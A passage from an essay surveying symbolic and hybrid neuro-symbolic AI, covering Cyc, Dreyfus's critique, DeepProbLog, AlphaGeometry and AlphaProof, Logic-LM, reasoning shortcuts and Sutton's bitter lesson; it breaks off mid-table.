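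Logicians tried to express the same assumption as a general default that facts normally persist. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the obvious versions failed. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. We should conclude that the gun stays loaded and the man dies. But the logic equally allows that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man survived, since each outcome requires one exception to the default. In 1991, Raymond Reiter gave a neat solution for many cases, in which a fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false.

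This largely solved the logicians' problem, but philosophers had a broader one in mind. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to get its spare battery out of a room before a bomb explodes. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that moving the battery won't change the colour of the walls. People ignore irrelevant facts without considering them. A rule-based system needs some way to find the few relevant facts among millions, and better logic doesn't provide one.

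### Dreyfus and the replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that rules were difficult to extract from experts because experts don't use them. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to whole situations. A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver does it without thinking. An expert pressed for rules will therefore recite the ones beginners learn. In one informal experiment, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

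Dreyfus also argued that rules alone cannot be sufficient. Every practical rule has exceptions, so someone has to judge whether it applies. If they use a second rule to decide, they need a third to decide whether the second applies, and so on. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up in a shared culture.

Herbert Simon replied that intuition is just recognition. He and William Chase found in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct it much better than weaker players, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Simon inferred that masters have learned to recognise tens of thousands of patterns. Each pattern could serve as the condition of a rule, and Kaplan might have been applying such rules without knowing it. Other defenders of AI replied that a machine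 needn't work as people do. Dreyfus, who had been scathing about chess programs, lost to one in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves.

These replies refute the idea that a machine can't match an expert by following rules, and MYCIN's results with meningitis also count against it. But Dreyfus was largely right about knowledge engineering. If expertise consists of tens of thousands of patterns that the expert can't describe, Simon's theory explains why interviewing the expert will not uncover them. Neural networks can learn such patterns from examples, so the argument is much stronger against hand-written rules than against machines in general.

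### Cyc

Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down common sense once, so that every other program could use it. He began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had set up to compete with the Fifth Generation project. Cyc is the longest-running test of the idea of adding more knowledge. It continued through the AI winter, so a lack of commercial interest in the late 1980s can't explain its results.

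The original plan for Cyc was to spend ten years encoding a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, along with the common sense that readers need to understand them. Lenat and colleagues expected the articles to take about 150 person-years at one paragraph a day. They left out perceptual knowledge, such as what things look like. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. For Cyc to infer the same, someone had to encode that people react only to events they know about, that the dead know nothing, and that news about famous people reaches their enemies.

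In 1985 each new article required adding dozens of common-sense entries to Cyc. Lenat's team guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one entry for every ten, and that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to process articles without human help.

By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million hand-written statements and 100,000 concepts. The team had dropped the kind of certainty factors that MYCIN used, because dozens of people could not assign consistent numbers to hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, Cyc treated most statements as true by default and grouped them into contexts. For example, you can normally see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. This was a sensible way to handle exceptions, but someone still had to write the contexts.

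Cyc did produce some useful software. One early prototype searched personnel records for absurdities, such as employees hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask in English for patients who met certain conditions. The software was to explain why it had chosen each patient. The CIA and Goldman Sachs also sought Cyc's help, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The magazine quotes Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc and later joined Google, as saying that techniques rooted in Cyc have touched most people's lives.

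But Cyc did not become general. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu estimates that its 30 million rules took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, makes this hard to check. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may also explain Cyc's lukewarm reception outside the company. Even so, Lenat had expected reading and machine learning to start taking over from hand-written rules in the mid-1990s, but people went on writing the rules for decades.

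Language models have since undermined one of the project's main premises. In 1995 Lenat asked how a program could tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and how the answer changes if "feared" becomes "advocated". He wrote that statistics about words could not settle these questions. By 2020, neural networks trained on text were correctly answering about 90% of a standard set of such questions. Understanding language does take a great deal of common sense, as Lenat argued, but he was wrong that people had to write it down first.

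### Cyc and language models

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), published in July, a month before Lenat died, proposed combining the two approaches. It listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, including explaining its conclusions, revising them when new information arrives, and recognising what it doesn't know. In the combined system, a language model could suggest new facts for Cyc to store, and Cyc could check the model's statements, draw further conclusions and show the source of each step.

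They also explained why most symbolic systems use simpler logic than Cyc does. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. A logic that can express everything we can say in English, including such distinctions, makes an inference engine run much too slowly. Cyc avoids this by using many specialised modules, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly.

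The proposal's weak point is translation. To check a sentence, the system must first turn it into Cyc's logic, and if it misreads the sentence, even flawless reasoning will check the wrong claim. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Lenat and Marcus complained that ChatGPT could not say whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, even after it had told them that he kills himself at the end. Current models have no trouble with such questions, so the best remaining reason to add something like Cyc is that its conclusions are easier to audit. After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Cyc would not be a drop-in replacement for language models, but that its goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense still had to be met.

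### What survived

Symbolic AI has lasted best where people can state a problem exactly. Banks and insurers use business rule engines, which descend from expert-system shells, to apply their policies on loans and claims. The company decides the rules, so nobody has to extract them from an expert's intuition. Planning programs scheduled military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1999 one helped control a NASA spacecraft for a few days. Constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of conditions, draw up timetables and look for faults in chip designs. Proof checkers now verify major mathematical results found by AI.

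Knowledge graphs, which search engines use to answer factual questions, resemble Cyc most closely. They store facts as links between two things, such as Paris and France. This makes them fast, but even "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", one of Lenat's examples, fits the format awkwardly because it relates three places.

### AlexNot

The strongest recent case for purely symbolic AI is AlexNot, the program that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at negligible cost. It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Candidates lose points for length and for errors, so a general rule such as "every cell falls to the bottom" scores higher than a list of the cells' new positions. AlexNot varies the better candidates through an evolutionary search, and hand-written detectors for ideas such as movement and counting guide the search.

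AlexNot undermines the common belief that symbolic programs can't handle new problems. It works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, and produces a solution that people can read. Case and Danger also built a version that rediscovered equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

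But AlexNot solves only about 13% of the puzzles, while the best systems built on neural networks now solve over 90%. More computing might not help much. If each step in a program can be any of 50 operations, every extra step multiplies the number of possible programs by 50. Matching the 2025 contest winner's spending per puzzle, which is about 5,700 times AlexNot's, would then extend an exhaustive search by only about two steps. An evolutionary search is less wasteful, but it still needs good guidance about where to look.

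Case and Danger got a better result by combining AlexNot with the contest winner, a neural system called NVARC. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's own test, compared with 24.03% for NVARC when it won. Case and Danger say that the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

### Symbolic AI by the sceptics' own standards

The main strength of rule-based systems is robust reasoning. A planning program works equally well when the names in a problem are disguised, and it can follow a rule for a million steps without losing its place. But someone must first translate the situation into suitable symbols. Language models are much better at interpreting a badly worded request or a case that nobody foresaw.

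Harnad's grounding argument was originally aimed at systems that use only rules. These systems have a worse grounding problem than today's language models because they have no equivalent of training on images, video or robot movements. LeCun's objection to learning from text applies even more strongly to Cyc, which received only what its developers thought to write down.

Chollet would give AlexNot some credit for learning efficiently from a few examples. But by his measure, its hand-written detectors count as prior knowledge, and they only cover coloured cells. Sutton's demand is harder to meet, because an expert system repeats its mistakes unless an engineer corrects it.

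Symbolic AI on its own is therefore further from AGI than language models are, under every definition discussed so far. None of the five sceptics, including Marcus, proposes relying on it alone. The best argument for it is reliability, but consistent answers are much less useful in cases its programmers did not have in mind. MYCIN, for example, would have given McCarthy's cholera patient the same inadequate treatment every time.

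## How hybrid systems join neural networks and rules

Hybrid systems combine neural networks and rules so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Belle and Marcus list six weaknesses of purely neural systems: they struggle with structured reasoning, need a lot of data, can't easily incorporate expert knowledge, are hard to explain, may give answers that violate a constraint, and perform worse when conditions change. Explicit rules address several of these directly. A bank that must never lend to children can state this in a one-line rule, whereas a neural network would have to learn the rule from past decisions and might still break it.

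Belle and Marcus conclude that hybrids are "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. They think reliable answers about the world require a world model, which a hybrid can contain. They find it hard to imagine another approach that would handle knowledge and correctness rigorously, unless scaling turns out to be enough. But they warn that a network may break rules that were part of its training, or learn something its designers did not intend, and that no formal method captures every kind of harm.

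The claim that hybrids are necessary is the weaker half of this argument. LeCun's world models would rely neither on scaling up language models nor on written rules. He may be wrong, but the argument doesn't show it. How bold a claim this is also depends on what counts as a hybrid.

### Strict and loose definitions

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, allow any computer program to serve as the symbolic part of a hybrid system. Their definition therefore includes language models that call tools, and even industrial software in which ordinary code surrounds a network. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, require symbols with a defined meaning, such as logical rules or database queries, that constrain or check the network's work. They would count a chatbot that writes a formal query for a reasoning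 program to check, but not one that only looks up a web page. Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, excludes all systems made of separate, interacting parts, arguing that engineers now build every complex AI system that way.

The claim that AGI will need a hybrid is almost trivially true under the loosest definition of "hybrid", because any useful AI product contains some ordinary code. The claim becomes substantial, and could be false, under a strict definition. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" and decline to settle whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, but their demand for a separate logical solver only makes sense under a fairly strict definition.

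In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz offered a more practical way to sort hybrids, dividing them into six types by how the neural and symbolic parts connect. In some, logic shapes the network during training. In others, the main program is a symbolic search that calls a network to guide it, or a network turns its input into symbols and passes them to a reasoner. Most of the systems below fit one of these patterns, though some combine two.

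### Logic inside training

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepProbLog, a programming language in which a logical rule can call a neural network. Their best-known example is adding two handwritten digits. The programmer writes the rule for addition, and the network learns to recognise the digits by training on pairs of images labelled only with their sum.

Suppose that the images show a 3 and a 5, and the label is 8. Partway through training, the network gives these probabilities:

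```
image 1:   3 (0.9)   2 (0.1)
image 2:   5 (0.8)   6 (0.2)

3 + 5 = 8     0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
2 + 6 = 8     0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
3 + 6 = 9     0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
2 + 5 = 7     0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
```

The correct pair contributes 0.72 to the probability that the sum is 8. Another pair that sums to 8 contributes 0.02, so the total is 0.74 and the error is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30.

The program then has to work out how each reading of an image contributed to the error. The pair 3 and 5 accounts for 0.72 of the 0.74, or 97%. Given that the sum is 8, the probability that the first image is a 3 therefore rises from 90% to 97%, and the probability that the second is a 5 rises from 80% to 97%. Training moves the network's outputs towards these revised figures, so it strengthens "5" more than "3", because the 5 started with a lower probability. At the start of training, when the network's outputs are no better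 than guesses, the most useful examples are those with extreme sums, because a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros and a sum of 18 from two nines.

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that took both images and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate because, they explain, it only has to learn ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn a hundred combinations of them. With a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers without further training.

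In another test, the programmer wrote a sorting procedure but left a gap for deciding when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier system that filled the same kind of gap scored only 21% after training on lists of four.

The written rule applies to lists of any length, which is a good answer to Marcus's complaint that networks fail outside their training data. However, the programmer had already solved the hard part by supplying the sorting procedure. Chollet would count that procedure as prior knowledge, so by his measure the result is little evidence of the system's own intelligence.

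Systems like DeepProbLog guarantee that their reasoning follows the rules, but not that they perceive the input correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) that these systems give zero probability to any answer that contradicts the rules. DeepProbLog may misread a 5 as a 6, but once it has read two digits as 3 and 5, it can't give their sum as 9. Some other methods only penalise violations during training and then discard the rules, so they offer no such guarantee in use.

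### Degrees of truth

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that also lets rules influence training, but uses fuzzy logic. A value of 0.9 is a degree of truth, as when we call someone fairly tall, rather than a probability. The designer replaces "and", "or" and "for all" with formulas that give a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible.

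*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the method to records such as loan applications, and gives this formula for "for all":

```
1 − ( ((1 − u₁)^p + ... + (1 − uₙ)^p) / n )^(1/p)
```

Each *u* is the degree to which the rule holds in one case, and the designer chooses *p*. Suppose a rule is completely true of two applications and 0.4 true of a third. In ordinary logic, the general rule would be false. Here it is 0.8 true if *p* is 1, the plain average, and 0.65 true if *p* is 2. Larger values of *p* bring the result closer to 0.4, the worst case.

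Fuzzy logic takes less computation because the system doesn't have to add up every combination of concepts, which DeepProbLog had to do with the digits. But it can distort the rules. "It is raining" and "it is raining and it is raining" mean the same thing, but if "and" multiplies degrees of truth, as it commonly does, the first may be 0.8 true and the second only 0.64. Under probability theory, both would be 0.8. Marconato and colleagues also note that a Logic Tensor Network may give an answer that violates its rules, even though it uses them when it answers.

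### A network that guides a search

Many geometry problems need an extra point or line that the question does not mention. Once it is in place, the rest of the proof may be routine, but there are endless possibilities to choose from. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published by Trieu Trinh and colleagues in January 2024, divides the work accordingly:

1. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the known facts until it proves the goal or runs out of new conclusions.
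2. If it runs out, a language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint of a side.
3. The engine adds the new facts and returns to step 1.

In a simple case, the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The engine can't deduce this from the given facts, so the language model adds a point D at the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching pairs of sides, because AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and both triangles share AD. Their angles therefore match too, including those at B and C.

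People wrote the engine's rules, but the language model learned from 100 million computer-generated proofs rather than human ones. Software produced these proofs by drawing random figures and deducing what it could about them. About nine million of the proofs needed a construction.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Solver | Problems solved |
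|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

With the network, the system solved 11 more problems than the symbolic engine alone, and seven more than the engine with the best human-written advice. However, this comparison somewhat understated what symbolic AI could do. A few months later, Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop with purely symbolic methods, by adding an algebraic technique from the 1970s. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems in 2025, slightly more than the average gold medallist.

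AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, extends the idea to other kinds of mathematics. It searches for proofs in Lean, which displays what remains to be proved at each point. A network suggests possible next steps and estimates how promising each branch of the search is, and Lean rejects any invalid step. The search follows the promising branches, and when it finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest those steps again.

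To get enough practice problems, the developers had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because they were usually still statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The systems had easier conditions than the contestants, since people translated the problems into formal language beforehand and some solutions took up to three days.

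Lean guarantees that an accepted proof follows from its axioms, however the network came up with it. A wrong step therefore can't get into the finished proof, which answers LeCun's worry about errors building up over a long answer. AlphaProof also learns from the results of its own attempts, as Sutton thinks an intelligent system should. It can do this only because Lean can check definitively whether each attempt is correct. Few employers or patients could judge a system's work so definitively. Chiatti and colleagues add that people can inspect the proof but not how AlphaProof chose its steps, since it cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma. The objection about grounding doesn't arise, because everything a proof uses about a triangle or a prime number comes from axioms and definitions.

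These systems were strong evidence that hybrids can do what neither part could then do alone. They are weaker evidence that hybrids are necessary, because the language models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary English and used no proof checker. However, people had to check those proofs by hand.

### A language model that hands over to a solver

DeepProbLog and AlphaGeometry both need a specialist to write their rules in advance. In Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes the rules by translating each problem into formal logic. A conventional solver then works out the answer. If the solver can't read the translation, it returns an error message, and the model tries again.

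Having GPT-4 translate problems for a solver, rather than reason in words, raised its accuracy on one set of logic problems from 68% to 80%. On questions from an American law-school entrance test, accuracy rose from 35% to 43%. But on a third set, simple deductions about invented creatures, GPT-4 got 99% right by itself and only 83% with the solver, because translation can introduce mistakes into problems the model could already solve.

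The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formal statements, but a mistranslation can get past it, as it could in Lenat and Marcus's plan to check language models with Cyc. Take "Only members may enter. Ana is a member. May Ana enter?" The answer is that we can't tell, since there may be other conditions, such as a ticket. A model could easily translate the first sentence the wrong way round:

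```
correct:   if X may enter then X is a member
wrong:     if X is a member then X may enter
```

The solver concludes from the second version that Ana may enter, and it gives no error message because the syntax is correct. Belle and Marcus acknowledge the problem. They cite tests from 2023 in which models connected to mathematical software still failed word problems because they lacked the common sense to set up the calculation.

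In Kambhampati's proposal, LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a complete plan, and separate programs called critics check it for faults. One may check that every action is possible, and another that the plan stays within a budget. The critics report any faults to the model, which revises the plan until it passes every check or the attempts run out. People normally supply the critics' rules, though a language model can help to draft them.

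An accepted plan is therefore correct by the critics' rules, which Kambhampati thinks a language model alone can never guarantee. But the model may not find one. With up to 15 rounds of criticism, GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems, compared with about a third without criticism. When the actions had misleading names, it solved only about 10% even with criticism. In a test of travel planning, criticism raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from about 4% to 21%.

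That last result shows how much the method depends on the plans the model proposes. Without critics, GPT-4 solves 4% of problems. If each of 15 attempts had that same independent chance of success, the model would solve about 46% (1 − 0.96¹⁵). The actual figure was far lower, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems despite the criticism. Conventional planners already handle Blocksworld, so LLM-Modulo makes more sense for tasks such as travel planning, where people describe what they want in words and no planner covers everything they might ask for.

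### Right answers from wrong concepts

A hybrid can also obey every rule and give the right answers even when its symbols don't have their intended meanings. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) analysed these failures, known as reasoning shortcuts, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They arise when training rewards the final answer and nobody labels the intermediate concepts.

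Suppose that a system like DeepProbLog trains on only two examples, a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. The correct reading of the digits fits both examples, but so does this one:

```
image of 2 → 4        4 and 5 are read as 3 + 6 = 9
image of 3 → 1        3 and 2 are read as 1 + 4 = 5
image of 4 → 3
image of 5 → 6
```

The system has no errors to learn from. But if it then has to add a 2 and a 4, it will answer 7.

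More varied data can solve the problem in this case. If the training set includes each digit added to itself, the label for two 4s is 8, and only 4 gives 8 when doubled. In other tasks, more varied data doesn't help. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the system sees three images and knows only that the first two digits add up to the third. The system can satisfy this rule every time by reading every image as 0.

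Shortcuts are more worrying in a self-driving car. If the rule is to stop for pedestrians or red lights, the car can still stop whenever it should even if its network classifies pedestrians as red lights. Marconato and colleagues (2023) imagine someone reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive at pedestrians, and the system's explanation would wrongly cite a red light.

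This undermines two of the main attractions of hybrids, which are readable explanations and reusable concepts. It also bears on Harnad's argument that a neural network could ground a system's symbols. Attaching a network to the symbol "pedestrian" doesn't ground the symbol in pedestrians unless the training distinguishes pedestrians from everything else that leads to the same answer.

Designers can't easily tell in advance whether a task is free of reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding this is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large task. The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) found that a handful of labelled examples greatly improved the concepts a system learned, including on real driving images, though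 someone still has to know which concepts to label.

### The cost of exact reasoning

Two images of single digits have 100 possible readings, and DeepProbLog can evaluate them all, but two 15-digit numbers have 10³⁰. Software can often avoid listing every reading, for instance by adding one column at a time and carrying, but not every problem can be broken up this way. In general, the exact calculation is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and the time it takes can grow exponentially.

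Symbolic reasoning also runs poorly on modern hardware. Graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on long rows of numbers, whereas a logical search jumps around in memory and branches often. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six hybrid systems and found that the symbolic part of AlphaGeometry did 19% of the arithmetic but took 64% of the time. Another hybrid, which fills gaps in a text while obeying constraints, took more than five minutes per task on a desktop graphics processor. The team also designed a processor that would run such systems 12 to 50 times as fast.

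Faster chips help only up to a point if the number of possibilities grows tenfold with each added digit. Marra and colleagues nevertheless argue that hybrids can scale, contrary to common belief. Approximate methods have handled proteins with thousands of interacting amino acids, and some algorithms can stop early and give upper and lower limits on the exact answer. These approaches usually provide weaker guarantees, which matters because guarantees are one of the main reasons to build a hybrid.

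### Narrow domains

Research on hybrids has grown quickly. Mättas and colleagues analysed 152 papers in detail, mostly from 2020 to mid-2026. But *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) observes that most hybrids have a small neural part and work in one area. Experts can write rules for a narrow subject, but Cyc showed how hard it is to cover everything a language model can discuss. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2026) reports that the success of purely neural systems has raised doubts about whether hybrids can compete, especially in language and vision.

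The best hybrids work in fields that people had already formalised. AlphaGeometry's rules came from more than two thousand years of geometry, yet its first version could not express about a third of recent Olympiad geometry problems. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models, too, reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where such formal systems exist. They propose building similar systems for medicine, law and other fields, with a small specialised model for each. This would revive much of the work of the expert-system era, and they would still need to show that it would be more successful this time.

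Marra and colleagues, whose paper came out of a French workshop in October 2026, set more modest goals. They doubt that academic researchers can compete with companies to produce the next major application, and suggest using rules where data or computing power is scarce or where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a shield, a program that blocks a robot's unsafe actions while the robot learns and afterwards. A shield can enforce a rule such as "never enter an occupied room", but only if the robot's sensors detect that someone is there.

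A hybrid system with human breadth would have to handle subjects for which nobody has prepared rules. Among the designs described here, only those like Logic-LM come close, because the language model writes the rules for each problem. But those rules are only as good as the model's understanding of the problem, which the sceptics doubt.

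## The opposing view that general learning makes built-in rules unnecessary

Nearly every hybrid needs people to write rules for it. Many AI researchers think this work is wasted in the long run, because a general learning method with enough data and computing power will find the rules it needs, including many that nobody could have written down. If they are right, AGI by any of the definitions discussed so far does not need hand-written rules.

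### The bitter lesson

The classic statement of this view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which starts from the falling price of computing. Researchers usually plan a project around the computers they have, and with fixed computing power the easiest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. But if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. A faster machine doesn't improve a hand-written chess rule, but it lets a program that searches or learns do more searching or learning.

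His first example is chess. A program can search by trying each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player gives about 1.5 million sequences. Good programs skip most of them, but a faster machine can still look further ahead. Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and researchers who had tried to encode how masters think objected that people don't play that way.

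Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so the same search would cover almost four billion sequences. Researchers spent years trying to build human knowledge into Go programs so that they would need less search. The programs that finally won combined search with learning, using games against themselves to work out which positions were good. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

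Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and eventually an approach based on search or learning does better. He concludes that the world is too complex for built-in theories of space, objects or symmetry, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering such things.

The ARC contests later made the same shift from hand-written operations to neural networks. Robotics may be next. Zvi quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo than most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic employee Alex Albert's prediction that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too".

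### What the winning programs kept

Deep Blue relied on a good deal of chess knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but it scored them using thousands of features its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves. It also had the exact rules of chess and an explicit search procedure, both standard in symbolic AI. Newell and Simon's lecture on physical symbol systems treated search as the main way such systems solve problems. Sutton himself names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. His lesson therefore counts against hand-coded knowledge much more than against symbols.

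Google DeepMind's game programs show which parts a designer could leave out:

| Program | Trained on human games | Given the rules for looking ahead | Explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | yes | yes |
| MuZero (2019) | no | no | yes |

AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go but no human knowledge of how to play, and it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. MuZero was not given the rules either. It learned to predict the consequences of moves, and matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi. Both programs still used a built-in search to choose their moves.

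The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had used their own insight to design the networks behind the success in vision. A convolutional network applies the same small detector across the whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately on the left and on the right. Sutton had mentioned this feature, but as one of the few ideas about images that still needed building in.

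Later work favoured Sutton's view. In 2020, a Google team trained a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have. It did worse than those networks after training on about a million pictures, but matched or beat them after 300 million. Belle and Marcus cite the built-in geometry of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as close in spirit to neuro-symbolic AI. But the 2024 version dropped the part of the design that handled rotation, and learned from randomly rotated examples that a turned molecule is still the same molecule. In both cases, built-in structure reduced the amount of data needed, and designers could do without it once they had enough data.

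### Can a network learn variables?

Supporters of general learning can also claim that networks learn to process symbols by themselves. One test of this claim comes from Marcus's own research. In 1999, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", or ABA. The infants then heard new syllables, and paid more attention when these followed a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", or ABB. Marcus argued that the infants must have learned a rule with variables, because the syllables were new.

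Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to Llama3-70B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Each prompt had two complete examples and an incomplete one:

```
cup    river   cup
lamp   stone   lamp
horse  bread   ?
```

The model chose the right word 95% of the time. The words were random, so it couldn't rely on having met similar sequences before.

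Yang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible, concentrating on its attention heads. For each word, an attention head computes a score for every earlier word and passes on information mainly from those with the highest scores. They found three groups of heads, which work in order:

1. In the early layers, heads at the second "cup" pick out the first one and pass on its position instead of its identity. The network now represents "cup" as something like "A".
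2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt use the two examples to predict that another A comes next.
3. In the late layers, heads find the word that plays the part of A in the incomplete example, which is "horse".

To show that these heads affect the answer, the researchers compared sequences such as "cup river cup" and "river cup cup". Both end in "cup", but the word is A in the first and B in the second. When the researchers copied the early heads' activity at that word from one run into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other rule's answer. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to almost nothing, whereas switching off the least important heads in the same layers did so only once nearly all were off.

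This is good evidence against the idea that language models only retrieve and adapt familiar text. But it concerns two very simple rules in one model, and the copying experiment used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The variables were also imperfect, since activity in the first two groups still carried traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a problem's subject matter affects how well models reason, as it does with people. It would also fit the planning experiments, in which disguised names lowered models' scores without reducing them to zero.

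McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found related evidence in seven language models. They asked how a list of numbers can represent who did what. If a network simply added up the numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, a member of the team, proposed combining each word's numbers with numbers for its role. In the simplest version, which leaves out the verb here, each word's numbers go into the column for its role:

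```
cats = (2, 1)     dogs = (3, 5)

adding only:      (5, 6) for both sentences

                  subject  object
cats chase dogs      2       3
                     1       5

dogs chase cats      3       2
                     5       1
```

McCoy and colleagues fitted a more general formula of this kind to the numbers inside each network, then replaced the network's numbers with the formula's. The network's behaviour changed little, if at all. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the numbers for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for words in roles that were missing from the data used to fit it.

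This closely resembles the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required structured symbols, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure matters for intelligence. However, nobody built the structure in. The result is also stronger evidence about how a network stores a sentence than about whether it reasons correctly with what it has stored.

### Varied data and shortcuts

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task to find out what makes such mechanisms appear. For each trained network, they replaced the average internal activity for one rule with the average for the other, and counted how often the answer flipped to match. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule separately from the words. They measured it when each network first reached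 95% accuracy:

| Words in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
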